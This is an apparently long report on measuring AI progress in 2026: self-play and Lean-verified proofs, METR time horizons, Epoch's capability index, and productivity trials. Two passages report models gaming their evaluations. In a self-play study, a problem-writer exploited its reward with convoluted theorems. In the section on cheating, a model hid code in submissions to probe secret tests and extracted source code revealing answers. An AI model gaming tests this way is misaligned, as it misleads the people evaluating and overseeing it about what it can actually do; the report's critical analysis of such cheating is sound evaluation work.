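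Proof checking usually relies on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. A computer can therefore determine whether a Lean proof is valid without any judgement, much as it can determine the result of a finished chess game.

DeepMind's AlphaProof treated proving a theorem as a board game, with the unfinished proof as the board, each possible next step as a move, and Lean as the referee. The developers began with a language model already trained on human text, and used another model to translate about a million mathematical problems into Lean for practice. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.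 However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof learned mostly from problems people had written, whereas in full self-play the model would set its own. But researchers use the term "self-play" loosely. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common method in which a model learns to tell its earlier answers from expert ones and to produce answers more like the experts'. This can be useful, but it depends on the quality of human examples, and AlphaZero's main attraction was that it did not.

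### Why the gains fade, and how to extend them

R-Zero, a system from 2025, is closer to the original idea. It uses two copies of a language model. One, the Challenger, writes questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

reward = min(s, 1 − s)

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which suggests that the question is hard but within reach. The Solver then trains on its own most common answers as if they were correct. In chess, a mistaken belief eventually loses games. In R-Zero, a popular mistake becomes training data.

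Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds. They blame a lack of real variety. A question about chickens and rabbits can look different from one about cars and wheels, even though the same calculation solves both. Their system, R-Diverse, converts each question into a short program that would solve it, compares the programs, and penalises the Challenger for repeating anything from earlier rounds.

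With these changes, a small model kept improving at mathematics for five rounds. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 50.7 in three rounds and to 52.6 after five. Its average on three tests of general reasoning rose from about 22 to 31.5 in the first three rounds but did not increase in the last two.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that gains also faded in a related method that trains a model on its own answers. Two small mathematics models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points in the first three rounds, reaching scores of 40.3 and 50.6, but further training added little or lowered the score. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors had accumulated in the models' answers.

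The proof checker Lean does not accept popular mistakes, but self-play with Lean can still fail because Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-play in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They rewarded a problem-writing model for producing theorems that a solving model could prove only some of the time. The problem-writing model learned to earn this reward with long, convoluted statements, and eventually more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B". These theorems were difficult, but practising on them did not help with anything else.

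Bailey and colleagues fixed this by adding a third copy of the model, the Guide. The writer had to produce a simpler problem related to a specific unsolved one, and the Guide scored how relevant and how cleanly stated it was. The researchers multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty, so the writer gained nothing from a theorem that was hard but useless. Training then continued productively for 200 rounds on a set of 3,323 problems. By the end, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of them than a related 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each problem.

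The small model had an advantage in that comparison because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. The more useful finding is that the estimated long-run limit on solved problems was 7% higher with self-play than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted a curve that has a limit built in, so the fit cannot show whether self-play could go on improving indefinitely.

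Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went furthest in removing human data. Two networks began with random numbers. One wrote small computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The researchers first considered rewarding the writer for output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output just by adding random noise. They instead rewarded it for output that would push the learner further in the direction it had already been learning.

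The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images and speech improved along a regular curve as the researchers used more compute. They did use some real text and DNA to choose the training settings. The result is surprising evidence that some patterns are general enough to learn without training on natural data. But the learner cannot discover facts such as the capital of France this way, and predicting the next byte better is far from doing useful work.

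All these experiments used small models, and frontier companies may have better methods that they keep secret. Still, the results suggest that AlphaZero's steady improvement was a special case. In chess, an opponent of equal strength automatically provides suitable practice, but designers of self-play for language models have to define what makes a good problem, and the models exploit weaknesses in that definition.

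Investors are betting that someone will solve this. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The London company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The funding reflects investors' confidence in Silver and his approach, but the company has yet to show whether they are right.

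### Three famous problems in 2026

Meanwhile, language models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Three cases from 2026 differ in how hard the result was to check and how much people contributed.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture said that if a function is built from polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can reverse it. A counterexample is hard to find, but it is easy to check by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means that no function could reverse it.

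In September, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean. How much the model relied on people's work is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

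*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to its written one. An AI translating an argument into Lean may prove the theorem in a different way. Lean has then verified the theorem, but people reading the English text are studying an argument it has not checked.

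The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous of the three. It says that, apart from some trivial exceptions, all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased Claude model raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model's first 650 ideas all failed. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof, but on 20 November Alpöge released one for the hypothesis and a broader version of it.

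Alpöge contributed a good deal. In a statement quoted at length in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he says that he had secretly planned to work on the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every potentially relevant tool. He had the idea of combining two methods from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogue of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose report Torres summarises, contrasts these months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more compute, but assumed that both had helped.

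The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them:

- Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
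- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and reported the same output.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a subtly altered one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

This took about a day. Checking a conventional proof of such importance can take months or years.

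### How much of this is self-play?

The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof with Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that no expert had foreseen. In both cases, a trained model proposes steps, a search tries many of them, and an exact rule determines what counts as success. Developers also train such models with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, although companies publish few details.

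But AlphaZero began with only the rules, a network and a search, while Claude began with an enormous amount of human writing. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A mathematician also chose the problem and the line of attack. In Marcus's formula, k was very large. The proofs are therefore strong evidence for combining human knowledge with search and exact checking, but weaker evidence that a system could produce such proofs by self-play alone.

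### Why a new proof is stronger evidence than a test score

A model that solves an open problem cannot have memorised the answer from its training data, as sceptics have often suspected models of doing on tests. Memorisation is harder to rule out when the theorem has already been proved. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. The translation into Lean was impressive, but Claude could start from the published argument.

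A new proof can still use ideas from unpublished or little-known human work, which is why the dispute over Navier–Stokes matters. Selection is also a problem, because if researchers try a model on a thousand open problems and publish the twenty it solves, readers learn little about the other 980. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), argues that this objection no longer works. People had named the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as a sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody picked it afterwards for being easy, and forecasters had not expected a proof until around 2035. He is right about this case, but one success does not show how often AI can solve open problems.

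### Why checkable tasks advance fastest

A model that finds a proof only once in 1,000 attempts is still useful if Lean can pick out the success, because a mathematician can discard the failed attempts.

Suppose instead that the task is to write a business strategy, and that the only judge accepts every good answer but also 1% of the bad ones. If about one attempt in 1,000 is good, the judge will accept about ten bad answers along with it, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be good. More attempts do not improve that proportion. Training the model on the accepted answers will mostly teach it to fool the judge.

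Real judges can be much worse than this. Yu and colleagues gave nine AI judges 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without further guidance, the judges preferred the better answer only 36–54% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. A written marking scheme raised this to 64–84%. The test was small and deliberately difficult, but the improvement suggests that developers can make some open-ended tasks more checkable by spelling out what a good answer needs. Yu and colleagues also surveyed the research on self-play and found that most of it deals with tasks such as mathematics and programming, which don't require anyone to write such a scheme.

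AI can also sometimes find errors without formal code. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So the range of what machines can check is growing, at least for careful arguments that a single gap would invalidate.

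Even in mathematics, people want more than correctness. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This seems too strict, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and those theorems now hold whether or not anyone understands why. But explanation is a separate task that Lean cannot check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That task was also checkable, since a computer can count lines, but mathematicians will have to read the shorter version to judge whether it helps them understand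 the result.

Yudkowsky draws a narrower inference than the one people drew from AlphaZero. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that one can definitely test, including AI research. Some of that research can clearly be tested, since a computer can measure whether new code makes training faster. It is much harder to test whether a research direction deserves a year of a laboratory's compute, because the results come late and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced.

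## Benchmark trends and what they measure

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that a model managed something once. To measure how fast models are improving, researchers have to give models from different years the same tests. Most benchmarks are bad for this because they can't register further improvement once the best models score close to 100%, and their scores can't be directly compared with those on a harder replacement.

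Two organisations have tried to get round this. METR converts test results into lengths of human working time, and Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model a single score. METR's chart is the better known. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

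### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it.

METR first times people on tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's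 estimate instead.

METR then has an agent attempt every task six times. Software marks each run as a success or a failure, and people review any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the agent's chance of completing it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and each doubling of t lowers these log-odds by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p = 0.8.

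METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, then plots the horizons against release dates. The exponential trend therefore comes from the data rather than the method.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long list of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

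### GPT-5 and the one-day task

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how to use the curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix the whole curve. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, while at 50% the logarithm is 0. The step from 25 to 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings, so

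β = 1.39 / 2.45 ≈ 0.57

An eight-hour working day is 480 minutes, which is another 1.81 doublings beyond 137 minutes:

log-odds = −0.57 × 1.81 ≈ −1.03

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.03) ≈ 0.26

GPT-5 therefore had about a 26% chance of finishing a one-day task of the kind METR uses. Ord's simpler assumption of a constant failure rate gives only 9% from the same 50% point, so the choice of curve matters a good deal for success rates away from 50%.

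The 26% is an average over tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So if it fails a one-day task, a second attempt won't necessarily go better.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480. If success still falls at the same rate as tasks get longer, GPT-5's chance of finishing an eight-hour task could be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

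### Why the doubling time keeps shrinking

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the update METR published that November, but gives no confidence interval.

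These three figures cover different periods and different sets of tasks, so they may not show the steady acceleration they appear to. METR's January comparison makes it possible to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks. Brackets show METR's confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using original estimates for models before 2023 |
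| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, horizons have grown faster in recent years than over the whole period. That suggests a real acceleration, although the last row is based on few models. The columns differ mostly because METR changed the tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. These changes lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214, making the trend across the same models steeper.

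*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR measured on both its old and new tasks. On a logarithmic scale, each unit of progress on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.21 units on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.21 gives about 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131. So the change of tasks can explain nearly all the difference between the two estimates for models since 2023.

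The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is inside January's confidence interval and longer than the 89 days METR had already estimated for models since 2024. It is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up again during 2026, but much better evidence that the fast trend continued for most of another year. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold annually.

### Too few long tasks

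METR's measurements become less certain as models improve. The January revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and says she doesn't take the number literally because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

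The November update added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are also estimates.

Bad estimates of human time distort the trend less than they distort the horizons themselves. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

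An error that affected only the long tasks would distort the trend. In METR's January data, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 6.5 doublings. If experts' guesses for long tasks were twice the true times, there would be one fewer doubling, and the doubling time would be about 18% longer. ErnestScribbler couldn't test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data.

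Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that some of the doublings that took models past GPT-4 were easier than others, and forecasters shouldn't assume that every doubling represents the same amount of progress.

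### How much depends on METR

Costa's audit began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones, which he abandoned because the public data couldn't support a forecast. He collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Many forecasts assume a relationship between the compute used to train a model and what it can do, but only seven of the systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Companies had stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the compute of most closed models, and none of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a METR horizon.

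Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, or 73%, came from METR. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results share that flaw, and combining them won't correct it. The percentage describes the evidence people usually cite for fast progress, not AI research as a whole, because Costa chose his sample partly to study the link between compute and capability. Such heavy reliance on one source is a good reason to look for a second measure that uses different tests.

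### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. A standard version of the model is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 27%, one with 150 would score 73%, and one with 180 would score 98%.

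Nobody knows the models' abilities or the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because any test hard enough for the new one is too hard for the old one. But models from the years between share tests with both, so the two can still be compared indirectly. A benchmark that has become too easy does little harm, because two models that both score 98% on it can still differ on harder ones.

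Epoch AI says its index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

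Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. It warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes the earlier rate uncertain too. In a separate summary, Epoch AI compares this change with METR's horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came at roughly the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch later fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to rapidly accelerating growth, to four measures of capability. Three of the four showed acceleration, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

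Two groups using different methods both found that progress sped up in 2024. It is less clear whether it has sped up again since. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, divides the index by company and argues that the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company got a single boost from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later, so treating the two boosts as stages in one accelerating process would count the same advance twice. This reading is plausible but not established, because the data for a single company are sparse.

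A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks only, but 164 on the software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### Whether growth is "exponential" depends on the scale

Epoch's index has risen roughly in a straight line since 2024, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially. These findings are compatible. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is

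h = 2^(α/β)

If a model's ability, α, rises by the same amount each year and β stays the same, h is multiplied by the same factor each year. Steady progress in ability then looks exponential when converted into hours.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a unit of AI capability for which this is true. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not that one is twice as good or that this year's improvement was bigger than last year's.

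Lewis is right about capability in general, and his argument undermines claims that AI has "hit a wall" as much as claims that it is growing exponentially. But human time is still useful to a manager who wants to know whether an agent can take over a three-day job. That judgment depends on whether METR's three-day tasks are like the manager's, and doesn't require a universal scale of intelligence.

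### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks mostly don't resemble real jobs, as METR acknowledges. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. Real jobs usually involve other people and goals that nobody has fully written down. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

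METR replies that the trend may carry over even where the level doesn't. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. If messy work follows the same trend several years behind, champions expect the right kind of progress too early. The main evidence against this is Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records, in which the gap widened between June and October 2026. Those records cover only a few months at one company, but they concern actual work.

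In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's testing to tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

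METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, though the bar was apparently lower than what METR's staff would actually use. Verbal ratings on a handful of tasks can't yield a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. The judgement tasks therefore show a clear current gap, but not how long it will last.

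### Half the time is not good enough

Sceptics often object to the 50% threshold because a tool that fails half the time is no use for many jobs. METR answers that a 99% horizon would be very hard to measure, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher thresholds.

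If that is right, a higher success threshold only delays when a model becomes good enough for a job. On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon is 2.45 doublings below the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten and a half months after reaching 50%. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute, which is about eight doublings below the 50% horizon, so models would reach 99% success nearly three years after reaching 50%.

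That last figure extrapolates the curve far beyond what METR has measured. A few rare kinds of error could stop a model from ever reaching 99%, even if its success on average tasks kept rising. Sceptics are therefore right that a 50% horizon of a week doesn't mean an agent can replace someone for a week. But to dismiss the trend because of the 50% threshold, they would need evidence that reliability is growing more slowly than capability, as Rabanser and colleagues found on two other benchmarks.

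### Training for the test and cheating on it

Companies can raise scores by training models on problems that resemble the tests. METR keeps some tasks private and won't run them through an outside service that stores the data, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers. Epoch's index has some protection too, because tuning a model for a single benchmark would hardly change the total.

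Neither precaution removes a more basic bias. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked, and automatic benchmarks consist entirely of such tasks, so models get the most practice at whatever is easiest to test. Their gains on these tasks are real but probably overstate progress on everything else. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tried six models, including the two ranked highest on its index, on its own staff's work, none met its standard for employees.

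Models also sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another the model extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

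According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The second figure is about 24 times the first, a difference of more than a year of progress even at the fastest growth METR has reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered none of the values reliable.

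Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong if the aim is to learn whether a model can do the work. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, though, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. The lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the better guide for an employer, who can't use a program that only appears to work. Reviewers can also miss cheating, which would make the measured time horizon too long.

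### Exponential growth or a series of S-curves

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and a technology's progress can look exponential until shortly before it levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted an S-curve as well as they fitted continued exponential growth. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Its growth begins to slow at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its final height. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, months before the paper appeared.

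They also proposed a model with two sources of progress:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

Here h is the 50% horizon, B is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from training on huge amounts of text, and R is the contribution of reasoning. B and R follow separate S-curves over time, and R is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each effect. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep the total rising after base models start to level off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough, the whole curve would then flatten.

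Ge and colleagues measured each curve's fit by its mean squared error, which was 340 for METR's exponential, 204 for the two-part S-curve and 27 for the single S-curve. Because the errors are squared in minutes, this comparison strongly favours curves that fit the newest models. Predicting two minutes for a model whose true horizon is two seconds is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds only about 4 to the squared error, while missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes adds 400. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, which gives early models as much weight as late ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They present their model as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

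METR had a more general objection to S-curves. When the data come only from the rising part of the curve, tiny differences in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is also why the data couldn't rule out a plateau in February, and both sides had to wait for new models.

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. On METR's original tasks, the leading models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. If that was half the curve's final height, the ceiling was a little over three hours. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. The lower end of the confidence interval Cotra gives for that estimate, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. METR had switched to its new tasks by then, but the switch raised no model's horizon by more than 55%.

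The two-part model remained plausible longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. It predicted a plateau after that, but in November METR reported models finishing week-long tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both results depend on estimates of how long the tasks take humans, but those estimates would have to be badly wrong for progress to have plateaued.

New data also contradict the idea that base models had no room left to improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 base models. The figures give each model's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, on code from OpenAI's own projects. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

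This doesn't mean that base models have become seven times as useful each year, or that capability is growing seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The figures also come from one company and one kind of text.

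The broader idea behind the two-part model has held up. Ge and colleagues prove that if several S-curves begin one after another and are multiplied together, their product keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off. A chart of the product can't show whether another curve is about to begin. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. After that, companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets grow, unless they get more from the same chips.

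## Trials and tests on real work

METR's and Epoch AI's charts show how well models do when working alone on prepared tasks. Employers usually want to know how much more their staff get done with AI than without it. Researchers can measure this with a randomised controlled trial, which randomly decides who may use AI, or on which jobs. Other researchers have let models work alone on office tasks or paid freelance projects and had experienced people judge the results.

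### METR's trial of open-source developers

The best-known trial had a result that hardly anyone expected. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

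Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each job. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. The 246 jobs took two hours on average.

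The list of jobs had to come before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or proposed changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one job into several. With the jobs fixed in advance, METR only had to compare times:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

AI made the developers take 19% longer, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without it took about 119. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

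The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless for other programmers, or that later models wouldn't help these developers. The developers' mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason for caution whenever staff, including those at AI companies, report that AI speeds them up.

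### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, covering more than 800 jobs by 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

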